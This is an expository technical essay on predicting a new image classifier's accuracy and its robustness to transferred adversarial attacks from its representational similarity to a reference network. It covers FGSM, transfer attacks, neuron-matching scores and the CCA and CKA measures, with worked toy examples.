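# Similarity to a trained reference network as a predictor of a new model's accuracy and its robustness to transferred attacks

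## The proposal to judge a new network by its likeness to a known one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program gives mostly correct answers on a collection of examples. Evaluators can learn very little from the weights about how the network will behave on new inputs, so they mostly rely on testing. Some researchers have proposed an additional check that takes little effort, which is to compare the new network's internal activity with that of an older network whose accuracy or resistance to deliberate attack is already established. If the two respond to the same inputs in much the same way, they suggest, the new network probably shares the older one's good qualities.

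Suppose a bank regulator sends an auditor to examine a new program that reads handwritten digits on cheques. The developer hands over the program but keeps the training data, which consists of customers' cheques. The auditor also has an older digit reader with a long and well-documented record, and two hundred unlabelled photographs of digits. The older program is the *reference network* and the new one is the *candidate network*. What can the auditor learn about the candidate by running the photographs through both?

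### What there is to compare

A network of this kind consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With incoming values of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −3, the sum is 0.4, and this function leaves it unchanged. The neuron's output for a given input is called its *activation*. The first layer works on the pixels of the image, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. The last layer produces a probability for each of the ten digits. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

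Suppose one hidden layer of the reference has 100 neurons. Its outputs for the two hundred photographs form a matrix with 200 rows, one per photograph, and 100 columns, one per neuron. This matrix is the layer's *representation* of the photographs, and photographs used this way are called the *probe set*. A comparable layer of the candidate might have only 60 neurons, so its matrix would have 200 rows and 60 columns. The rows of the two matrices correspond because both networks received the same photographs, but the columns do not, because training usually starts from random weights and neuron 7 of one network has no special relation to neuron 7 of the other.

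A comparison therefore needs a rule that takes two such matrices and produces a number. *TopoAlign* (2026), which presents a visual tool for the same purpose, describes a large family of these rules. Each scores the similarity of two models on a shared set of inputs, and no single rule captures every aspect of similarity. This similarity is usually called *alignment*, and a statement that two networks are "highly aligned" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Here the word means only likeness between two networks. In AI safety, it concerns whether a system does what people want, and *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses "representational alignment" in that sense, for a match between a model's activations and human expectations.

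### Why the developer's own test may not satisfy an outsider

A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers hold back some labelled data and measure accuracy on it. Accuracy on inputs not used in training is called the network's *generalisation*. The developer of the digit reader will have a figure for it, say 98 per cent.

The auditor has reasons to doubt the 98 per cent figure. The held-back cheques probably come from the same customers and scanners as the training cheques. If none of those customers writes a seven with a bar through it, the test doesn't measure how well the program reads barred sevens. The developer also chose the test set, and may have tried many versions of the program and kept the one that scored best on it, which would inflate the score.

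Ehsani Oskouie, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring Cross-model Neuronal Correlations in the Context of Predicting Model Performance* that validation relies heavily on things the developer controls, such as training data and in-house simulations, while monitoring after release catches failures only once they have happened. They want a test that outsiders can run independently, and they propose measuring how similar a new network is to a "well-audited" reference. Regulation adds to the demand for measurement. Cox and Bunzel (2025) write in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that, under the EU AI Act and emerging security standards, companies need to quantify their exposure to attacks as well as defend against them.

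### Adversarial examples

The attacks in question rely on *adversarial examples*: inputs that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a network misclassifies them. A person looking at the altered image would usually still give the right answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a simple recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

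$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $J$ is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel shifts by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

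In a toy example of the effect, a single neuron outputs a weighted sum of an image's four pixels, where a positive sum means "seven" and a negative sum means "one". The weights are (2, −1, 3, −2) and the image, a seven, is (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the neuron correctly answers "seven". To lower the sum, an attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, changing each by $\epsilon$ = 0.05, a twentieth of the brightness scale. The image becomes (0.45, 0.65, 0.15, 0.45) and the sum becomes 0.9 − 0.65 + 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the answer changes to "one".

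The sum fell by 0.4, which is $\epsilon$ times the average size of a weight (2) times the number of pixels (4). Goodfellow and colleagues use this product to explain adversarial examples: a tiny change per pixel can have a large total effect when there are many pixels. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with the same average weight, a change of 1/255 per pixel, one step on the usual grey scale, moves the sum by more than 6. Real networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the method to work. In their best-known illustration, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

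FGSM is a weak test of robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its inventors designed it for speed and that it does not search for the smallest change that would fool the network. A network that withstands FGSM may still fail against a slower, more thorough attack.

### Attacks that carry over from one network to another

To compute the gradient an attacker needs the network's weights. Specialists call an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box and an attack with little or no knowledge black-box. Somebody trying to cheat the bank's digit reader would normally be in the second position. A *transfer attack* gets round the lack of access by borrowing another network:

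1. The attacker obtains a *surrogate*, a network for the same task whose weights are open to inspection.
2. On the surrogate, the attacker computes a perturbation for each image, with FGSM or some other white-box method, and adds it to the image.
3. The attacker feeds the altered images to the *target*, the network under attack.
4. The attacker, or a tester playing that part, counts how often the target now gives a wrong answer.

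*Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out a strict form of transferred attack, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the examples. Other forms allow queries. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) began by having a remote classifier, hosted by the company MetaMind, label 150 images of digits. They trained a surrogate on these labels, made new images by shifting existing ones in the directions that changed the surrogate's output most, and sent the new images for labelling too. After six rounds they applied FGSM to the surrogate, and with $\epsilon$ = 0.3 the remote classifier misclassified 84.24 per cent of the resulting images.

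In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that existing transfer attacks tend to use information a true outsider would lack, such as the target's training dataset or its number of classes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classifies such partial knowledge as a grey-box setting. This distinction matters for small experiments, where it is convenient to train the surrogate and target on the same images.

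An attack's success on the surrogate is also a poor guide to its success on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples from 1,000 images on one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on others. Plain FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2 per cent of the images and a different classifier, VGG-16, on 54.6 per cent. An iterated version, which takes ten small steps and recomputes the gradient each time, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 per cent but VGG-16 on only 36.5 per cent. A network's measured resistance to transferred attacks may therefore change with the surrogate or the attack method.

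The result also depends on which images one counts. Suppose a target classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly. After the attack, it still classifies 57 of those 90 correctly and, by luck, 3 of the other 10.

- Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, here 40 per cent.
- *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly beforehand, which keeps old errors off the attack's account. That gives 33 out of 90, or 36.7 per cent.
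- Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues report relative loss of accuracy, the drop divided by the starting accuracy: (90 − 60)/90, or 33.3 per cent.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the field, accepts both success rates and losses of performance as measures of transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, use a different formal definition, which counts every input on which the target's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong.

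Relative loss can mislead when the networks start with different accuracies. A network that falls from 96 to 72 per cent has lost a quarter of its accuracy, while one that falls from 80 to 64 per cent has lost a fifth. The second network looks more robust by this measure, even though it classifies only 64 per cent of the attacked images correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the first.

### The two claims, and what the check requires

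Under the proposal, high alignment with an accurate reference indicates that the candidate is accurate too, including on inputs outside its training data, and high alignment with a robust reference indicates that it is robust. Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues make both claims. They call a high score against a network known to be accurate and robust a "strong indication" that the other network performs well and will probably generalise, though they add that the inference is not entirely precise. They report as a finding that stronger correlation with a robust model goes with higher robustness, but later write that such a correlation "may suggest" some robustness in the other model. They present their score, which pairs individual neurons across the two networks, as a complement to ordinary evaluation.

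The claims about accuracy and robustness may call for different references. *Adversarial training*, in which a developer trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, is one of the few defences that have held up, but according to NIST it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. The auditor's most robust reference may therefore not be the most accurate one. Resembling an attacker's surrogate could also make a network less robust, since Cox and Bunzel expect attacks to transfer better between similar networks.

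The check needs the activations of both networks on the probe set, but it does not need labels, training data or the developer's test suites. Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues note that it still depends on data, because the score can vary with the choice of probe images. The auditor must also be able to run the candidate and read its hidden layers, which a developer who sells the classifier only as a web service will not ordinarily allow.

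An auditor with that much access has simpler options. One is to measure the two networks' *output agreement*, the share of photographs on which they name the same digit. This requires only their final answers, so it also works on a sealed product. Another is to label the photographs and measure the candidate's accuracy directly. Labelling two hundred digits takes perhaps half an hour, and if the candidate gets 95 per cent of them right, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. A similarity score is most useful where correct labels are expensive or slow to arrive, as with medical scans. Elsewhere, it is useful only if it provides information that output agreement and measured accuracy do not.

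Researchers have studied the two claims in several ways. Theory can show what does and does not follow from a given definition of similarity. For example, if an exact copy of the reference network has its output labels "one" and "seven" swapped, every hidden activation still matches, but the copy gets nearly every one and seven wrong. In controlled experiments, researchers train many small networks that differ in one respect, such as the amount of training data or the use of adversarial training. This lets them identify what caused a change in alignment or accuracy, but only for networks of that kind. Large collections of pretrained models are closer to what an auditor would meet in practice, but the models differ in architecture, size and training all at once, so a correlation across them may reflect little more than which models belong to the same family. Researchers also test the measures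 themselves by checking whether a score drops when a network's behaviour changes and holds steady when it does not. If a measure fails, any correlation between its scores and accuracy is hard to interpret.

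## Comparing networks neuron by neuron

To compare the two digit readers, the auditor can start by looking for a counterpart in the reference for each neuron of the candidate. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because rearranging them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's answers. Even a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, therefore describe a neuron by its activations over a fixed batch of inputs, which for the auditor means one column of the matrix.

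The usual measure of likeness between two such columns is the Pearson correlation. For neurons $u$ and $v$ with activations $u_i$ and $v_i$ on $n$ inputs, and with means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, it is

$$\rho(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 when $v$ rises exactly linearly with $u$, −1 when it falls exactly linearly, and near 0 when the two have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on scale, so a neuron with outputs between 0 and 50 can match one with outputs between 0 and 0.5. If a neuron gives the same output for every input, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. This is a problem in practice because a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero may well output zero for a whole probe set.

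A toy case with four inputs will serve for most of this section. Network F has two neurons, both in layer 1, with activations u1 = (0, 1, 2, 3) and u2 = (1, 0, 1, 0). Network G has v1 = (3, 2, 1, 0) in layer 1 and v2 = (0, 1, 1, 2) in layer 2. For u1 and v2, subtracting the means leaves (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−1, 0, 0, 1). The products add up to 3, the squares to 5 and 2, and 3/√10 is 0.95. The four correlations are:

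| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1.00 | 0.95 |
| u2 | 0.45 | −0.71 |

Testers have to decide whether a correlation of −1 counts as a perfect match or as no match. The argument for counting it as a match is that the next layer can multiply by a negative weight, so u1 and v1 give it the same information. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) describe a neuron in an English-to-Arabic network that tends to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. Its closest counterpart in one of their English–French networks had a correlation of −0.69 with it, so a search for positive correlations alone would have missed this match. They take the absolute value of the correlation, as do Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues. A neuron's *best-match correlation* is its highest absolute correlation with any neuron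 of the other network.

### Rules for pairing neurons

The simplest rule matches each neuron to the most similar one in the other network and lets several neurons share a match. In the toy case, ignoring signs, u1 matches v1 and u2 matches v2, while in the other direction v1 and v2 both match u1. A network scores well under this rule if it has every pattern of the other network, regardless of how many copies it has. A high score is easy to get when matching runs in only one direction. If a candidate's sixty neurons all duplicated a single reference neuron, all sixty would have perfect matches. Matching in the reverse direction would reveal the problem, because the other 99 reference neurons would have no similar neuron in the candidate.

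In one-to-one matching, no two neurons can share a partner. An algorithm searches for the assignment with the highest total correlation, which in the toy case pairs u1 with v1 and u2 with v2 (1.71, against 1.40 for the alternative). This rule can penalize networks too heavily for using different numbers of neurons to represent the same pattern. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one network that represents human faces with six neurons and another that uses five. Five pairs match well, and the sixth neuron gets an almost unrelated partner. If the layers have 100 and 60 neurons, 40 neurons have no partner, and the tester has to decide how they count toward the score.

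A stricter rule keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. In the toy case u1 and v1 qualify. The neuron u2 prefers v2, but v2 prefers u1, so u2 and v2 both drop out. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applies a looser version to image networks of very different kinds, including generators as well as classifiers. Its procedure runs as follows:

1. An image generator produces 1,600 images, which also go through a second network.
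2. Each unit's output is a small map with one value per image position. The procedure stretches the maps to a common size and correlates them over all images and positions, comparing units from any layer with units from any other.
3. A pair survives if each unit is among the other's five closest.
4. Units of the generator that match each other in the same way go into one cluster, so that several edge detectors count as one concept.

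*Rosetta Neurons* uses only positive correlations. In the toy case, this would change every pair, matching u1 with v2 and u2 with v1. The rule also does not penalize unmatched units. The method typically found around fifty shared concepts. It is better suited to finding such concepts than to grading a network, because a candidate could have fifty good matches and thousands of neurons unlike anything in the reference.

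### Neurons that recur and neurons that do not

Matching neurons by correlation goes back to Li and colleagues, who in 2015 trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The classifier, a 2012 design, had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights across the image, and each set produces a *channel*, a map with one activation per position. Li and colleagues treated each channel as a single unit and compared only units in the same layer.

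Some units had near-perfect counterparts in the other copy, while many had none. These are the shares of units in one network without any counterpart above 0.5 in another:

| Layer | Units without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

The four networks were almost equally accurate, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent on the validation images. Networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can therefore differ in most of their middle-layer neurons, so a low neuron-level score is poor evidence that a candidate is worse than its reference. The four networks use an old design, but one example is enough to show that such differences are possible.

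The choice of correlation does not seem to explain the missing matches. Li and colleagues repeated the one-to-one matching with mutual information, which also registers non-linear relations, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Some matches are missing partly because neurons can correspond in small groups rather than one to one. When Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, they needed an average of 4.7 predictors per unit in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. In the three later layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

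When neurons in two networks match, the match seems to reflect what the neurons do. Uriot and Izzo tried to combine two trained networks by averaging their weights, which normally ruins the result because it averages neurons with unrelated functions. After they reordered the neurons so that well-correlated ones shared a position, the combined network kept the abilities of the original two, and they report a lower validation loss than the originals had.

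Bau and colleagues found that shared neurons matter for performance too. They ranked 500 neurons of an English–Spanish translator by best-match correlation with other translators. Setting the top fifty to zero lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom fifty to zero lowered it by 2 to 3. This gives the proposal some support, since the neurons that recur across networks contribute much of the translator's performance. However, Bau and colleagues compared neurons within one network, and the auditor needs to compare whole networks.

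### The score with a depth penalty

Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues turn best matches into a single number for two networks. For each neuron $u$ of network F, let $u^*$ be the neuron anywhere in G with the highest absolute correlation, and let $v^*$ be the same for a neuron $v$ of G searching in F. With $\ell$ for a neuron's layer number and $|F|$ and $|G|$ for the numbers of neurons, the score is

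$$S(F,G)=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u\in F}\frac{|\rho(u,u^*)|}{1+|\ell(u)-\ell(u^*)|}+\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{v\in G}\frac{|\rho(v,v^*)|}{1+|\ell(v)-\ell(v^*)|}\right)$$

Partners in the same layer count in full. If they are one layer apart the correlation counts for half, and if they are two apart for a third. The toy case gives:

| Neuron | Best match | Absolute correlation | Layer distance | After the penalty |
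|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | v1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| u2 | v2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.35 |
| v1 | u1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| v2 | u1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.47 |

Without the penalty, F's neurons average 0.85 and G's average 0.97, which gives a score of 0.91. With the penalty, the averages fall to 0.68 and 0.74, and the score falls to 0.71.

The method picks each neuron's match before applying the penalty. For u2 it picks v2, whose correlation of 0.71 shrinks to 0.35, although v1 in the same layer would have contributed 0.45. Applying the penalty first would give an overall score of 0.73. The difference is small here, but it grows with depth, since a neuron whose best match is nine layers away keeps only a tenth of its correlation, even if a nearby neuron matches it almost as well.

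The penalty is based on the assumption that similar neurons should be at similar depths, and it measures differences in depth by the absolute number of layers. Suppose the reference has one hidden layer, and a candidate copies this layer and then passes the activations unchanged through four more hidden layers of the same width. Both networks give identical answers to every input, and every best-match correlation is 1. Yet the candidate's neurons receive 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 according to their layer, an average of 0.46, and the score cannot exceed 0.73. A moderate score between a shallow and a deep network may therefore reflect only the difference in depth.

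The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Every neuron in one network must be compared with every neuron in the other, so doubling the size of both networks quadruples the work. The first layer of the classifier that Li and colleagues studied has 96 channels with 55 by 55 positions each, or 290,400 activations per image. Comparing two such layers takes about 84 billion correlations activation by activation, but only 9,216 channel by channel.

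For large image classifiers, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues use what they call partial correlation, which compares only one late block of each network, such as the third transition layer of the DenseNets. They prefer late layers because they consider the representations there more meaningful. A partial score does not measure differences elsewhere in the network, and it depends on which layers are chosen as counterparts. They also cut the probe set to ten images for these classifiers.

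### How well unrelated neurons match by chance

With only ten images, searching hundreds of candidates for the one that correlates best with a given neuron will turn up a high correlation even if none of them is related to that neuron. Statisticians call this maximal spurious correlation, and its size can be derived geometrically.

The Pearson correlation of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as Zhang (2015) explains in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*. Each vector is a neuron's list of $n$ activations with the mean subtracted and the result scaled to length 1. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, so the vectors lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If a neuron's activations are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, its vector is equally likely to point in any direction in that space. *Distributions of Angles in Random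 Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the density of the angle $\theta$ between two random vectors in $p$ dimensions as proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{p-2}$. With $p=n-1$ and $r=\cos\theta$, the density of the correlation $r$ is proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$.

For ten inputs the exponent is 3, and integrating gives the probability that one unrelated neuron stays within $x$ of zero:

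$$P(|r|\le x)=\frac{35}{16}\left(x-x^3+\frac{3x^5}{5}-\frac{x^7}{7}\right)$$

At $x$ = 0.79 this is 0.9935, so a single unrelated neuron exceeds 0.79 about once in 150 tries. With 100 independent neurons to choose from, the probability that all of them stay below is 0.9935 to the power of 100, or about one half. The typical best match among 100 unrelated neurons is therefore 0.79. The same calculation for other sizes gives these medians:

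| Probe inputs | Best of 100 unrelated neurons | Best of 1,000 unrelated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

These values are calculated from the density above, not taken from published measurements. Reading "typical" a little differently gives slightly lower figures. With ten inputs, one unrelated neuron in a hundred exceeds 0.76 and one in a thousand exceeds 0.87. Zhang derives an approximate upper limit for the best match among $k$ neurons over $n$ inputs, $\sqrt{1-k^{-2/(n-2)}}$, which the best match rarely exceeds when $k$ and $n$ are both large. For 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, it is 0.12. By any of these calculations, a best match of 0.8 over the auditor's two hundred photographs is strong evidence that the neurons are related, while the same match over ten photographs is almost no evidence.

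Real activations are neither Gaussian nor independent, which can raise or lower the chance level. Neurons in one layer often duplicate each other, so a thousand of them may provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a match, which lowers the chance level. Rarely active neurons raise it. Suppose each neuron is active on only one of ten images, chosen at random. Any two neurons active on the same image have a correlation of exactly 1, so a neuron compared with a hundred others will almost certainly have a perfect match. Neurons in two trained networks may also agree because both respond to something as simple as the brightness of the image.

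The Gaussian calculation is therefore a reason to be cautious about small probe sets, but it should not be used as an exact threshold. Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues report a score of only 0.05 between two large classifiers on ten images, far below what the calculation gives for unrelated neurons. Neurons that stay constant on all ten images could explain the low score if the software counts their undefined correlations as zero. The depth penalty could also explain it.

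### Wide layers and rotated layers

The chance level also helps explain why wide layers raise the score. Adding a neuron to one network's layer can never lower the best match for a neuron in the other network, and sometimes raises it. If the candidate's layer grows from 60 neurons to 600, each reference neuron is compared with ten times as many neurons, while each candidate neuron is still compared with the same 100. The direct effect is therefore limited to the average over reference neurons, but it occurs even if the new neurons have learned nothing.

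Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues observe that more neurons per layer can raise the score, and they attribute this to the wider range of patterns a larger layer can recognise. That may also be true, but their formula has no term to separate the two explanations.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, use a baseline that goes some way towards it. For each neuron they find the best match in another network's neurons, and then the best match in a scrambled version of the same activations, in which random mixtures of a layer's neurons replace the neurons themselves. The difference, averaged over the other networks, is the *excess correlation*. For a neuron $u$ and $K$ other networks it is

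$$E(u)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(b_k(u)-r_k(u)\big)$$

where $b_k(u)$ is the highest correlation between $u$ and any neuron of the $k$-th network, and $r_k(u)$ the highest between $u$ and any of that network's mixtures. Both searches use the same inputs and equally wide layers, so most of what chance and width contribute cancels out. Gurnee and colleagues also used 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs, which leaves little room for luck. They call a neuron universal if its excess exceeds 0.5, while conceding that no principled threshold exists, and only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons passed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) keeps both the baseline and the threshold.

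The scrambling is approximately a rotation of the layer's axes, which makes it a fair baseline. It also shows a weakness of every score in this section, because a rotation can lower the score without changing the network's outputs or accuracy. For example, two uncorrelated neurons $a$ and $b$ with equal variance can be replaced with $a'=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $b'=(a-b)/\sqrt2$. No information is lost, since $a=(a'+b')/\sqrt2$, and the next layer's weights can be adjusted to produce exactly the same outputs. But the correlation between $a$ and its best match drops from 1 to 0.71. For 100 such neurons under a random rotation, the calculated correlation with the best match is typically about 0.27.

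The axes remain partly meaningful after training, because each neuron applies its fixed function to its own sum rather than to a mixture of sums. Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons with a large excess, which they would not have found if the axes were arbitrary. But the excess was small for most neurons, and Li and colleagues had already concluded that networks trained from different starting weights share low-dimensional subspaces (sets of patterns that a few neurons can jointly express) but not the individual neurons that span them. A candidate may therefore hold much the same information as the reference in a different mixture, and neuron-by-neuron matching will count much of that similarity as difference.

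## Comparing whole layers and turning layers into one score

In the toy case of the previous section, network G represents u2 only as a mixture of neurons. No single neuron in G has an absolute correlation above 0.71 with u2, yet u2 = 4 − v1 − 2·v2 holds exactly on all four inputs. Any layer that receives both v1 and v2 can therefore recover u2 with a weighted sum. A measure has to compare many neurons at once to detect this pattern in G.

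Trained networks seem to spread information over their neurons. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two copies of an image classifier from different random weights and looked for weighted sums of a layer's neurons, called *directions*, that both copies shared. In a fully connected layer, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons. Even 100 individual neurons, picked for their importance to the shared directions, gave lower accuracy than the first 20 directions. Raghu and colleagues infer that each direction draws on five or more neurons on average.

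### Differences that a measure should ignore

A measure is *invariant* to a change if the change leaves its score the same. Let $X$ be the reference layer's representation with the mean of each column subtracted. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, list six changes that researchers often want a measure to ignore. Four of them matter most here:

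- A *permutation* reorders the neurons.
- An *orthogonal transformation* replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q^{\top}Q=I$. It rotates or reflects the axes and preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Permutations are a special case.
- *Isotropic scaling* multiplies every activation by the same positive number.
- An *invertible linear transformation* replaces $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is any square matrix that has an inverse. This includes the other three, and it can also stretch one neuron while shrinking another.

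Raghu and colleagues want a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations, because the next layer can undo them by adjusting its weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a measure fails on wide layers. Once a layer has as many linearly independent columns as the probe set has inputs, linear combinations of its neurons can produce any pattern of values over those inputs. An invertible map can then turn any such layer into any other of the same width, so the measure gives them all the same score.

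The first layer of Li and colleagues' classifier produces 290,400 activations per image, so a matrix with one column per activation has more columns than most probe sets have images. When comparing two copies of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues avoid this practical problem by treating each image position as a separate input, which leaves 96 columns and gives each image 3,025 rows. Layers of different designs have no matching positions, so for these they count every activation as a neuron.

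Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction matters. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on their strongest directions. A measure that ignores these differences in scale gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their strongest directions or only in their weakest. Kornblith and colleagues therefore recommend measures that are invariant to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, but not to broader classes of transformations.

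### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical statistical method, finds one direction in each layer such that the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, with the condition that each new direction is uncorrelated with the earlier ones in its own layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. With $Y$ for the candidate's centred representation, $w_i$ and $s_i$ for the weights of the $i$-th pair and $p$ for the number of neurons in the narrower layer, the usual score is the mean of the resulting correlations:

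$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,s_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Ys_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

This score is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. In the toy case, if each network's two neurons are treated as one layer, the score is exactly 1 because v1 = 3 − u1 and v2 = (1 + u1 − u2)/2.

A perfect score means little with so few inputs. Four inputs leave three dimensions after centring, and each pair of neurons spans a plane. Two such planes always share a line, so the first canonical correlation would be 1 for any two networks of this size. Even with the auditor's two hundred photographs, which leave 199 dimensions, two unrelated layers of 100 and 60 neurons would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.50, because a random 100-dimensional subspace captures on average 100/199 of the squared length of any vector in that space.

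*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, removes faint directions first:

1. For each layer, compute the principal components, which are mutually uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance. Keep enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the layer's total variance.
2. Run CCA on the components that remain.
3. Average the correlations.

Raghu and colleagues regard the discarded directions as mostly noise. Discarding them makes the measure no longer fully invariant, since scaling up a neuron whose activations vary little can lift it over the threshold. The remaining directions all count equally, however much they vary.

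Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that a plain mean underestimates similarity. They compared a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that had settled early stayed stable, while the 100 least settled ones kept drifting, which suggests that the network did not need the latter. Their remedy, *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations:

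$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the pattern $Xw_i$ scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ holds the activations of neuron $j$. In a synthetic test, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of networks with a shared part and an unrelated part. As the unrelated part grew, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less and the weighted mean stayed fairly steady. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping reference and candidate can change the score.

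### Centered kernel alignment

A tester can also leave the neurons aside and compare how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to each other. For each layer, the tester takes the inner product of every pair of rows, which gives the square table $XX^{\top}$. Two hundred photographs produce a table of 200 by 200 entries whatever the width of the layer, and each entry refers to the same pair of photographs in both networks. Linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is the cosine between the two tables, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes it. Kornblith and colleagues show that inner products between neurons give the same number:

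$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Other versions replace the inner product with a function that gives more weight to small distances, but Kornblith and colleagues found these gave similar results in most of their experiments.

In the toy case, the centred neurons of F have inner products of 5 and 1 with themselves and −1 with each other, so the first factor in the denominator is √(25 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √28. For G, the values are 5, 2 and −3, so the second factor is √47. The four inner products between the neurons of F and those of G are −5, 1, 3 and −1, and their squares add up to 36. Linear CKA is therefore 36/√(28 × 47), or about 0.99. The neuron-level score was 0.91 without the depth penalty and 0.71 with it.

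This calculation has no equivalent penalty because it pools G's two layers. If the tester compares them separately, F's layer scores 0.98 with G's first layer and 0.94 with its second.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.99 has to do with the weak match for u2, which counts as one neuron in four in the neuron-level score. CKA accepts mixtures, and it also gives u2 little weight because its variance is only a fifth of u1's. Kornblith and colleagues make this weighting explicit by rewriting the formula in terms of principal components:

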